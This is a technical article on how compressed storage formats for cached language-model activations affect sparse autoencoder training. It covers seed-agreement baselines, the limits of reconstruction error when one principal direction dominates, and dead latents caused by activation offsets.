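Yeung also trained JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2, and the differences between viable formats became too small to rank them. Agreement was 26.4% for fp16, 25.3% for standardized and rotated int8, and 26.1% for the 4-bit version, compared with a seed floor of 23.7% to 24.2%.

The JumpReLU SAEs probably show low agreement because even a very small change to the data disturbs training in these runs almost as much as a new seed does. Agreement is no higher with fp16 than with 4 bits, so the extra rounding error at 4 bits can't explain the low agreement.

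Naive int4 reached only 13.7%, but the SAE trained on int4 data averaged 38.2 active latents per token, compared with 18.6 for the SAE trained on uncompressed data. The two dictionaries differ in sparsity as well as training data, so Yeung draws no conclusion from the comparison.

The low floor may not be typical of JumpReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for a billion tokens each. In a JumpReLU SAE with 93 active latents per token, 60% of latents reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 50% in a TopK SAE with 80 active latents. These figures can't be compared directly with Yeung's because the matching rule was looser, but they are not evidence that JumpReLU is less stable than TopK.

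Some of the largest public SAE collections, including both generations of Gemma Scope, use JumpReLU. For those SAEs, there is no direct evidence for ranking the viable storage formats.

### Is a new seed a fair standard?

The argument for using a new seed as the threshold is that researchers already accept that much variation. They have no reason to prefer the dictionary from seed 0 to the one from seed 1, so a format seems tolerable if it changes the dictionary less than a new seed does. *Quantifying the Impact of Lossy Compression on Neural Generative Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses a similar rule for neural networks that stand in for physical simulations. It compares 30 networks trained on the same raw data with three trained on compressed data, and treats the compression error as negligible if randomness in training makes the networks differ more than compression does.

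One objection is that the standard is very easy to meet. On GPT-2 at the basic budget, a format could displace three quarters of the live latents and still pass. That is a problem for someone who already has a labelled dictionary, but less of one for someone training their first.

The comparison also favours the storage format, because an SAE retrained on compressed data, unlike a reseeded one, shares the original's starting weights and token order. Mainly because of this, a format that did no more harm than the smallest change to the data would score about three times the floor. A multiple of 1.63 therefore reflects both the damage from rounding and the benefit of the shared weights and order.

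Yeung compared the original SAE with SAEs trained on compressed data with a different seed, so that a shared seed could not raise agreement. A new seed alone gave 23.0% agreement. Agreement was 24.5% for standardized and rotated int8 and 23.5% for the 4-bit version, so these formats added no measurable change beyond that from the new seed. Naive int4 altered the dictionary more than a new seed alone, lowering agreement to 14.2%.

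This is better evidence for 4-bit storage than the multiple of 1.63, because the two sides of the comparison differ only in the data. The result also held with longer training. At 98 million token-visits, SAEs trained on standardized int4 activations agreed 32.6% with SAEs trained on uncompressed activations from other seeds, and the latter agreed 33.4% with each other. The 4-bit cache in that test held somewhat less text, which could explain some of the small gap.

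The shared starting weights may explain the other puzzles too. With longer training, runs that start from the same weights have more time to diverge, so the multiples for viable formats fall towards 1. In the JumpReLU runs, the shared weights seem to have little effect from the beginning. If so, a harmless format should produce a multiple close to 1 once the starting weights no longer influence its SAE. A multiple well below 1 would still indicate damage.

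No version of this test shows whether the language model uses the latents that survive. As Yeung also points out, agreement measures which latents training finds reliably, and a reliable latent could still describe the model poorly.

### From 328 million token-visits to billions

The number of training tokens in Yeung's largest run is close to that in some current research. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), for example, trains each SAE on a single pass over activations from 300 million tokens, stored in bf16. The Gemma Scope SAEs, however, trained on 12 to 49 times as many tokens as Yeung's largest run.

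Dictionaries change a great deal between these amounts of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens. After 50 million, 29% did, although reconstruction was already close to the reference's. Yeung's basic runs used 33 million token-visits, so most of their latents may also differ from those that longer training would produce.

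Stability across seeds also keeps improving with more training. Lim and colleagues trained Pythia-70M SAEs with 64 active latents and could classify most of the latents as stable or unstable. Among the classified latents, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at 1 billion. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share was still growing at 10 billion tokens, though at a slowing rate. The seed floor for a large training run is therefore probably above 42.3%, if nothing else changes.

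But large SAEs usually differ in other ways too. Paulo and Belrose found that two seeds share fewer latents when the dictionary is wider or $k$ is larger. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* have more latents (between 32,000 and 128,000) and a larger $k$ than Yeung's main setting. Lim and colleagues classed 56% of all latents as stable after a billion tokens at $k = 128$, but only 3.4% at $k = 256$. The layer matters too. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 22% of latents at layer 4 almost never reappeared, compared with 3% at layer 10.

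Yeung's longest runs also read the same 20 million tokens about 16 times, while large projects use mostly new text. The repetition probably matters less than it seems. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that dictionaries with about 16,000 latents stopped improving at reconstruction after 20 to 40 million distinct activations. Yeung also compared new and repeated text directly, in runs of 98 million tokens counting repeats. With standardized int4, agreement was 38.8% after training on new text and 38.7% after training on repeated text.

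The failure of naive int4 is the result most likely to hold for larger runs, because it was below the floor at every site and fell further below it with more training. The case for standardized 4-bit storage is weaker for larger runs. At 328 million token-visits, it led a new seed by only 4 points, and Yeung did not report the test that changes seed and format together at that budget.

Part of the missing evidence may take little compute to collect. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 SAEs trained with additional random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity in each of several groups. Anyone could use them to measure how much a large JumpReLU dictionary varies between seeds, without training another SAE. Comparing a storage format's effect with that variation would still require at least one full training run on compressed activations.

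## Does reconstruction error reveal the damage?

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations, so FVU is the obvious check on a compressed cache. Yeung reported FVU for the layer 6 GPT-2 SAEs (TopK with $k = 32$, 12,288 latents, 33 million token-visits). It identifies the formats that fail badly but is almost the same for all the others, even though they keep very different shares of the original latents.

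| Storage format | FVU | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 0.1355 | 60.6% |
| int8, standardized and rotated | 0.1356 | 53.8% |
| naive int8 | 0.1356 | 46.6% |
| int6, standardized and rotated | 0.1355 | 45.9% |
| int4, standardized and rotated | 0.1359 | 37.7% |
| int4, with 16 channels in fp16 | 0.1361 | 37.6% |
| naive int4 | 0.1968 | 15.6% |
| PCA to 256 dimensions | 0.3640 | 7.8% |
| random projection to 256 dimensions | 0.8626 | 2.8% |

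The SAE trained on uncompressed activations also has an FVU of 0.1355. Going from fp16 to int4 with 16 channels kept in fp16 raises FVU by a relative 0.4% and lowers agreement by 23 points. Changing the seed could plausibly change FVU that much. Delisle and Tan trained five GPT-2 SAEs with different seeds, and their main measure of reconstruction error had a standard deviation of 0.2% of its mean. On average, a pair of those SAEs shared only 46% of their latents.

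The flat FVU is somewhat reassuring for anyone training a first dictionary, because a dictionary trained on a 4-bit cache reconstructs activations about as well as the original. But it doesn't show how many labels from an existing dictionary still apply.

### Why different dictionaries reconstruct equally well

SAE training rewards an accurate sum of directions, whichever directions go into it. The tilted latents that can rebuild a dominant direction are an example, and Delisle and Tan prove that they allow infinitely many perfect solutions. To reconstruct a vector of length $a$ along a direction $v$, two latents can tilt away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$ on opposite sides,

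$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $v$. If both have an activation of $a / (2\cos\theta)$, their sideways parts cancel and the sum is $a\,v$. Any angle below 90 degrees works, and so does any choice of $u$.

A dictionary can have properties that reduce this freedom. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* borrows one from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For every difference $z$ between two sets of latent activations that occur in practice, the decoder must roughly preserve length:

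$$(1 - \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\, z \rVert^2 \le (1 + \delta)\lVert z \rVert^2.$$

Now let two sets of activations, $f$ and $f'$, both reconstruct the same vector to within a distance $\varepsilon$. Their reconstructions are then at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so

$$\lVert f - f' \rVert \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}.$$

With a small $\varepsilon$ and a well-behaved decoder, $f$ and $f'$ must be nearly equal. But an FVU of 0.1355 means a typical error of 37% of an activation's typical distance from the mean. Even with $\delta = 0$, the bound would let $f$ and $f'$ differ by up to 74% of that distance. Low error is also only one of the paper's four conditions for a reproducible dictionary. The others are enough data, latents that are distinct from the ones they activate with, and enough variety in which latents activate together.

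Experiments on artificial data show that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to how many of the true directions an SAE recovers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-channel activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones.

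When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200 directions while explaining about two thirds of the variance. Yeung's main results use TopK, the type that did best in both tests, so this evidence is less worrying for those results than for results from other types of SAE.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B while restricting what they could learn. In one version, each decoder direction started at random and could turn by no more than 37 degrees. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones. An SAE can therefore achieve most of a good reconstruction score even if its decoder directions stay close to their random starting points.

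Reconstruction can improve while latents become less reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on a billion tokens each. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 86% to 90%, but the share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run fell from 62% to 50%.

Good reconstruction is possible with reproducible latents. The same researchers pooled latents from several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed nearly as well as a standard SAE. But the usual training loss doesn't favor reproducible latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

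### Which activations to score on

Yeung measured FVU by running every SAE on fp32 activations, whatever format it was trained on. Scoring each SAE on its own compressed data would be easier, since that data is already on disk, but the resulting FVU could be too high or too low.

Some formats make reconstruction easier by discarding information. Random projection from 768 to 256 dimensions keeps about a third of the variance. An SAE with zero reconstruction error on the projected vectors would still miss about two thirds of the variance in the original activations.

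Other formats make the task harder by adding noise that no sparse dictionary can predict. Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.1355 on clean activations, and rounding adds independent noise equal to 5% of their variance. If the SAE reproduces none of the noise, its FVU on the rounded data is

$$\frac{0.1355 + 0.05}{1.05} \approx 0.177,$$

although the dictionary is no worse.

Delisle and Tan found that an SAE can reconstruct vectors like those in its training data well but fail when other vectors are included. They trained a GPT-2 SAE after removing every vector with a norm more than ten times the median. On vectors below that cutoff, its FVU was 0.093, slightly better than the standard SAE's 0.094. On all vectors, its FVU was 3.5, far worse than always predicting the mean.

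### When one direction holds most of the variance

Even on clean activations, FVU can hide a large error because it weights each direction by its variance, and massive activations can put nearly all the variance in one direction. Delisle and Tan studied this in ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. Their TopK SAEs had 64 active latents per token and four times as many latents as channels. Each SAE trained on middle-layer activations from 5 million tokens, for about 82 million token-visits.

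In these layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most. If $w$ is PC1's share of the variance, FVU splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and FVU is close to $(1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models where they checked it. Five of the nine illustrate the range:

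| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.217 |

The Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, about 890 times the reported FVU. It explains less of the variance outside PC1 than the Gemma SAE does, despite a far lower total FVU.

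The GPT-2 FVU of 0.0044 is far below Yeung's 0.1355, probably mainly because the data differ, though the SAEs also differ in width and sparsity. If PC1 had held 97% of the variance in Yeung's cache and the SAE had reconstructed it well, an FVU of 0.1355 would imply an FVU of about 4.5 outside PC1, where predicting the mean would give 1. PC1 must therefore have held a much smaller share of the variance in Yeung's cache. This means Yeung's FVU probably measures most of the content of the activations, and stays flat because different dictionaries reconstruct that content equally well.

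Text length alone can cause such differences, because first tokens, where many massive activations occur, make up a smaller share of longer texts. Delisle and Tan ran the same released Pythia-160M SAE on texts of different lengths. When the length increased from 128 to 2,049 tokens per text, PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33% and FVU rose from 0.024 to 0.119. FVU outside PC1 barely changed, from 0.194 to 0.178.

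Total FVU understates the error outside PC1 by different amounts across released SAEs. FVU outside PC1 was typically about twice the total for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan tested, but only 2% to 5% higher than the total for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Qwen-Scope, it was typically about 99 times the total. Removing the 0.8% of vectors with extreme norms, as the Qwen Team did in training, reduced the gap to about 3% at the early and middle layers.

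### How a tiny storage error can become a large one

The same arithmetic applies to storage. What follows is an inference from Delisle and Tan's figures, not an experiment that anyone has run.

Let the total variance be 1,000 units, with 999 on PC1 and 1 everywhere else. A storage format has a squared error of 0.01% of the total, or 0.1 units. If that error falls outside PC1, it equals

$$\frac{0.1}{1} = 10\%$$

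of the variance there. The format seems harmless by the usual measure. A squared error of 0.01% corresponds to a relative L2 error of about 1%, close to what Yeung measured on GPT-2 for int8 with eight channels in fp16.

The storage format determines where the error falls. When thousands of channels share one integer scale, the error is spread across many directions, so any single direction contains very little of it. Floating-point error falls mostly on the large channels that make up PC1, and much less on the rest of the vector.

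The 10% is also an average over tokens. With one scale per token, only the tokens with massive activations get a large rounding step. In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 2% of tokens have extreme norms, so the error could ruin most of the content at those tokens and leave the other 98% almost untouched. A scale shared across many tokens would spread the damage to more of them.

In a model where PC1 accounts for 99.9% of the variance, FVU could miss even a complete failure. If a storage format kept PC1 exactly and erased everything else, an SAE that learned to reconstruct only PC1 would still have an FVU of 0.001 on clean activations. FVU did reveal the damage from naive int4 on GPT-2, and L2 distance ranked storage formats well on GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, but these results may not carry over to a model with one overwhelming direction.

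### The most important latents may be the least reproducible

If FVU is too coarse, a researcher might check whether the latents that matter most to the model survive compression, but this check can also fail in models with a dominant PC1. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by the effect of setting each to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 did not recur under another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. The pattern was the same in Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythias.

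The tilted latents explain why. Take the earlier pair with $\theta$ at 80 degrees. Each latent has an activation of about $2.9a$, most of it pointing sideways and cancelled by its partner. Removing both latents leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Removing only one leaves

$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta} \approx 8.3\,a^2,$$

because the partner's sideways part no longer cancels. Each latent therefore seems far more important than the two together.

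Delisle and Tan tested this account by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to PC1, which left the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In four models, this still caused 88% to 100% of the average damage. Only 38 to 106 latents per model, about 1% of the live ones, were tilted this way, but they took the top places in the ranking. In GPT-2, the 300 most important latents as a group recurred more often than average.

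The result depends on how the researcher measures importance. Setting a latent to zero is a drastic change. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero activation with another typical value for that latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred, but the figure for Pythia-1.4B was still only 27.5%. The pattern was also absent in both Gemma models, where PC1 is weaker, and in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

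The top 50 latents would be a poor sample for a storage test in the affected models. So few of them reappear after retraining with a new seed that a low rate after compression would be weak evidence of damage from the storage format.

### Removing the dominant direction before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, takes PC1 out of the SAE's job. They subtract the mean $\mu$ from each activation, remove the component along the unit direction $v_1$ of PC1, and train the SAE on what remains:

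$$x' = (x - \mu) - \big(v_1 \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,v_1.$$

When the SAE runs inside the model, the removed component and the mean are added back to its output, so the model still receives the large values it depends on and the SAE never has to reconstruct them.

| Model | Top 50 that recur, standard | Top 50 that recur, bypass | Reduction in FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.9% |
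| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 92% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 0.8% |

Bypass improved reconstruction by a large amount only for Qwen, where inserting the SAE's output into the model also did 44% less harm. At tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. Bypass frees those latents for other directions but adds one extra number per token. Reducing $k$ to 63 to compensate preserved 99% of Qwen's improvement and between 68% and 80% of the improvement in three other models.

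Leaving out every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 makes an existing SAE's ranking more reliable without retraining. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of live latents. Of the 50 most important latents that remain, 77.5% to 96% recur across seeds. The exclusion changes only the ranking, so reconstruction stays the same.

Neither remedy makes the whole dictionary reproducible. Between 44% and 68% of all live latents recurred, with or without bypass. An FVU that leaves out PC1 would be a better measure of reconstruction, but it might not change even if a storage format replaced many of the latents.

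## Does lossy storage produce dead latents?

Reconstruction error is also a poor measure of how many latents are dead, meaning that they never activate, because the other latents may reconstruct the activations well without them. Dead latents waste part of the dictionary, and their number varies widely. Simon and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with identical settings on several models and found that almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3.

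They traced much of this difference to offset channels, which have a large average and vary little around it. A storage format could therefore affect dead latents if it changes a channel's offset or erases the variation around it. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens, so the argument is mostly an inference from their results.

### How an offset kills latents before training

At the start of training, each latent's encoder direction $w$ is random and the biases are usually zero. If $\mu$ is the mean activation vector, the latent's score on a token splits into two parts:

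$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second varies with the text. Suppose one channel stays near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large channel adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation at every token, which keeps it positive. A weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never activates.

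Simon and colleagues calculated how many latents start out dead in this way. With $n$ channels and random directions of length 1, the fixed part follows a bell curve across latents, with standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. For a given latent, the part that responds to the text varies across tokens with standard deviation $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the vector of the channels' standard deviations.

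A latent is dead if its fixed part is so negative that no token can lift its score above zero. Among $N$ tokens, the largest lift is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.26. The share of latents below the threshold is then

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}.$$

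The number of channels cancels out, so only the ratio of offset to variation matters.

| $\gamma$ | $C / \gamma$ | Latents that are never positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 15 | 0.28 | 39% |

The share can't exceed 50%, because half of the random directions point towards the mean and get a positive fixed part. It depends only weakly on how much text the researcher checks. At $\gamma = 5$, it falls from 23% to 17% as the number of tokens rises from 10,000 to a million.

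TopK SAEs lose many more latents, because a positive score isn't enough. When $\gamma$ is high, the latents best aligned with the mean win at every token and shut out the rest. The formula for this case adds a term for the competition:

$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of latents. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, $t_k$ is 2.42. The formula then predicts that 94% of latents start out dead at a $\gamma$ of 5, and 98% at 15. These figures include the latents that are never positive.

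Simon and colleagues compared the predictions with real activations from 454 combinations of model and layer in 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. Across these combinations, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that were never positive and 0.89 with the share that never reached the top $k$. Both shares were measured at initialization.

The formula predicts too many dead latents when activations have heavy tails (more extreme values than a bell curve). At layer 29 of the protein model ESM3, the largest lift was typically 8 standard deviations instead of the predicted 4.3, so some tokens activated latents that were dead according to the formula.

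### Why training revives them slowly

A dead latent gets no gradient from the main loss, so its weights can't change, and it revives only if something else in the SAE changes. Latents that have positive scores but fall outside the top $k$ recover fairly quickly. The latents in the top $k$ learn to reconstruct the mean and then weaken, which lets others in. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on artificial data with a $\gamma$ of 20, recovery took about 200,000 steps.

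Latents that are never positive stay dead until the SAE's bias learns the mean and cancels the offset. At a $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias had moved about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps. After 2 million steps, it had moved about 90% of the way at a $\gamma$ of 20, but only 50% to 70% at a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, where 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

The bias learns a large mean slowly because the effect of changing a weight grows with the size of the input, while the effect of changing the bias does not. The live latents therefore learn the mean much faster, and once they reconstruct it, little error remains to update the bias.

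The absolute size of the offset therefore matters as well as $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of their latents started out dead. But AlphaFold3's mean vector has a length of about 80,000, compared with about 500 for ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of AlphaFold3's latents were still dead, compared with 83% of ESM3's.

The usual remedy is the auxiliary loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced a version at OpenAI called AuxK, which uses the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512. With $e = x - \hat{x}$ as the error left by the live latents, the full loss is

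$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error. Gao and colleagues also started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Without either measure, up to 90% of latents died in their tests on GPT-2 small. With both, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

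AuxK works less well against large offsets. In the version that Simon and colleagues tested, latents with negative scores get no gradient from the auxiliary loss either, and AuxK did not make the bias learn faster. It helped mainly by stabilizing latents whose scores were positive but might otherwise have turned negative while the competition was changing. This made a large difference at a $\gamma$ of 10 to 20 but not at 30 or more, where most of the dead latents had negative scores from the start.

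### What centering repairs

If the offset causes latents to die, subtracting it before training should prevent this. Simon and colleagues did so by setting the SAE's initial bias to the center of the activations. Without any auxiliary loss, the share of latents dead at initialization fell from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

The benefit of centering lasted through training. At layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of a standard run, compared with about 25% with AuxK and almost none with centering. The extra live latents were also useful, since a centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

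The choice of center can matter a great deal. In 15 of the 19 models, the mean works as well as the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. In the other four, a few token vectors with extreme norms pull the mean away from the rest. At layer 20 of the language model ModernBERT-Large, 34.5% of latents started out dead without centering, 88.3% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median.

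Centering also doesn't help much when nearly all the variation lies along a few directions, because latents that point in other directions are still never selected. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were still dead at initialization after centering. Dividing each channel by its standard deviation reduced this to 49%. PCA whitening, which gives every principal component the same variance, reduced it to zero.

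Language models are less prone to these problems. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But some layers have many dead latents at initialization. At layer 11 of GPT-2, 32.7% of latents never reached the top 64, and centering reduced this to zero.

### How storage could change the ratio

Simon and colleagues didn't compress any activations. The calculations that follow apply their formula to decoded vectors, and nobody has confirmed them by training SAEs.

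If rounding errors average out to zero and don't depend on the values, they leave the mean alone and add a little variance. The new ratio is

$$\gamma' = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert \sigma \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert^2}}.$$

At a site with a $\gamma$ of 1, the average squared length of the activations is $2\lVert \sigma \rVert^2$. A format with a relative L2 error of 10%, about the error of standardized int4 on GPT-2, has a squared error of 1% of that, or $0.02\lVert \sigma \rVert^2$, which lowers $\gamma$ to 0.99. Formats of this kind should produce almost no extra dead latents.

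Naive int4 can have a much larger effect if its rounding step is wide enough to round the ordinary channels to zero. In the earlier worked example, the large channel has a mean of 340 and a standard deviation of 5, and the variation in the other 767 channels keeps $\gamma$ at about 4. Naive int4 removes that variation, leaving only the standard deviation of 5 in the denominator, so $\gamma$ rises to 340 / 5 = 68.

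In an untrained SAE, each latent's score is now its weight on the large channel times that channel's value. Half of the latents have a negative weight and can never activate. The others rank in the same order at every token, so a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ always selects the same 32 latents, and all the rest are dead.

Centering the decoded vectors would barely help, because it can't restore variation that the format has erased; it can only remove an offset. The latents with the largest positive weights would activate when the channel is above its mean, and those with the largest negative weights when it is below, so at most 64 latents would ever activate.

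Real activations may be less vulnerable than this example. If a channel's values are normally distributed around zero, rounding reduces their variance only when the standard deviation is below about 0.3 steps. Above that, enough values round to a full step that the variance increases.

On GPT-2 layer 6, the measured rounding errors imply a step of about 6% of a typical vector's length. If all ordinary channels were equally large, their standard deviation would be about 0.55 steps. Naive int4 would then add variance and slightly lower $\gamma$, even though it rounds most of the ordinary values to zero. It would badly damage what those channels represent but create few dead latents through the offset.

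Pythia-1.4B may be closer to the worked example. At layer 16, naive int4 left existing latents with a mean correlation of only 0.16, which suggests that it erased much more of the ordinary variation there.

The danger may be greater when many tokens share a scale. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict the outputs of a model's MLPs. The library can cache activations in int8, with one scale per layer for each chunk of data. With zstd compression, this made the cache up to 3.6 times smaller.

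A single massive activation would set the int8 step for the whole chunk. Sun and colleagues recorded a peak of 2,600 and a median of 0.2 in Llama 2 7B. With those values, the step would be about 20, and nearly every ordinary value would round to zero. Leaving out the extreme tokens or normalizing the vectors before rounding would avoid this.

Standardized formats don't have this problem, but they don't center the SAE's input either. Yeung's decoder reverses every encoding step, including the mean subtraction, so the SAE trains on vectors with their original offset. To protect against dead latents, either the SAE's bias has to account for that offset or the decoded data has to be centered. The channel means saved in the file could serve as the bias's starting value, as long as extreme tokens have not distorted them.

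### A channel near 1,000 in bf16

Sixteen-bit storage rarely erases whole channels, but bf16 can flatten a channel whose mean is much larger than its standard deviation. The channel with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1 is an example, because neighbouring bf16 values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart. In the same range, neighbouring fp16 values are 0.5 apart.

In bf16, every value between 998 and 1,002 rounds to 1,000. If the channel is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1, that covers about 95% of tokens, and the rest round to 996 or 1,004. The stored values have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the originals. fp16 preserves nearly all the variation, because its rounding error has a variance of $0.5^2 / 12 \approx 0.02$, about 2% of the channel's.

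The loss would barely increase L2 distance, and it wouldn't raise $\gamma$ much either, since this is only one of hundreds of channels that vary. The more likely harm is that the SAE can't learn a latent for whatever the channel's small variations represented.

Subtracting 1,000 before rounding solves the problem. A value of 1,001.3 becomes 1.3, and bf16 values between 1 and 2 are less than 0.01 apart. The loader can add the 1,000 back in fp32, or leave it out to center the SAE's input.

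But this works only if the variation still exists when the activations reach the cache. Suppose the model keeps its residual stream in bf16 and a layer adds 1 to a channel at 1,000. The result, 1,001, rounds back to 1,000, and no later subtraction can recover the difference. Saving the activations in fp32 wouldn't recover it either, because the values were already rounded before they were saved.

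Larger offsets make it harder to choose between 16-bit formats. AlphaFold3's mean activation vector has a norm of about 80,000. If most of that lay in one channel, the channel's values would overflow fp16, and bf16 would store them in steps of 512. Subtracting the mean before storing the activations would avoid both problems.

### Counts of dead latents by precision

Yeung reports dead latents by storage format only for the JumpReLU SAEs he trained on GPT-2. About a third of latents were dead at the end of training on fp32 activations, and the share was about the same for fp16 and for standardized and rotated int8 and int4. Under naive int4, about a quarter were dead.

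The share of dead latents was similar for fp32 and the viable formats, which agrees with the calculation that ordinary rounding barely changes $\gamma$. The share was lower under naive int4, but that SAE also had about twice as many active latents per token. When more latents activate at each token, fewer are likely to be dead, so the lower share doesn't show that coarse rounding prevents dead latents.

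This effect can be strong even without compression, as Yeung's TopK SAEs show. Of the 12,288 latents in each SAE, 2,912 activated on more than 0.1% of tokens at $k = 16$, 4,860 at $k = 32$ and 8,269 at $k = 64$. Doubling $k$ from 16 to 32, a change much like the one in the JumpReLU runs, increased the number of live latents by two thirds.

Other work also links sparsity to dead latents:

- *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial activations, found more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 15, even with an auxiliary loss. Many of them still activated occasionally, but too rarely to count as live.
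- *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) found that SAEs with a smaller $k$ took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some never finished.
- Simon and colleagues increased the L1 penalty on a centered ReLU SAE for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. At the strongest setting, about 80% of latents died during training, although none had been dead at the start.

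A fair comparison of storage formats would therefore need SAEs with the same L0. TopK SAEs would meet this condition, but Yeung doesn't report the number of dead latents in his TopK SAEs for each format. JumpReLU SAEs need more care because their L0 can drift for reasons other than how activations are stored. In chanind-goodfire's tests, for example, storing the optimizer's state in 8 bits raised L0 from 17.3 to 69.8.

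Yeung's SAEs are also a weak test of whether offsets cause dead latents. GPT-2's $\gamma$ is low, and Yeung sets the decoder bias from the first batch of data. If the encoder subtracts that bias, as it does in Gao and colleagues' design, the SAE starts roughly centered in any storage format. If it didn't start centered, his basic run of 8,000 steps would be far too short for the bias to learn a large offset.

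One other count of active latents by precision comes from *monosemanticity and quantization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, but it concerns rounded weights rather than stored activations. The post describes SAEs trained on a two-layer language model and on versions of it with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, slightly fewer latents were active than at full precision. With 4-bit weights, more than 80% of latents fell below the post's activity threshold of 0.00001.

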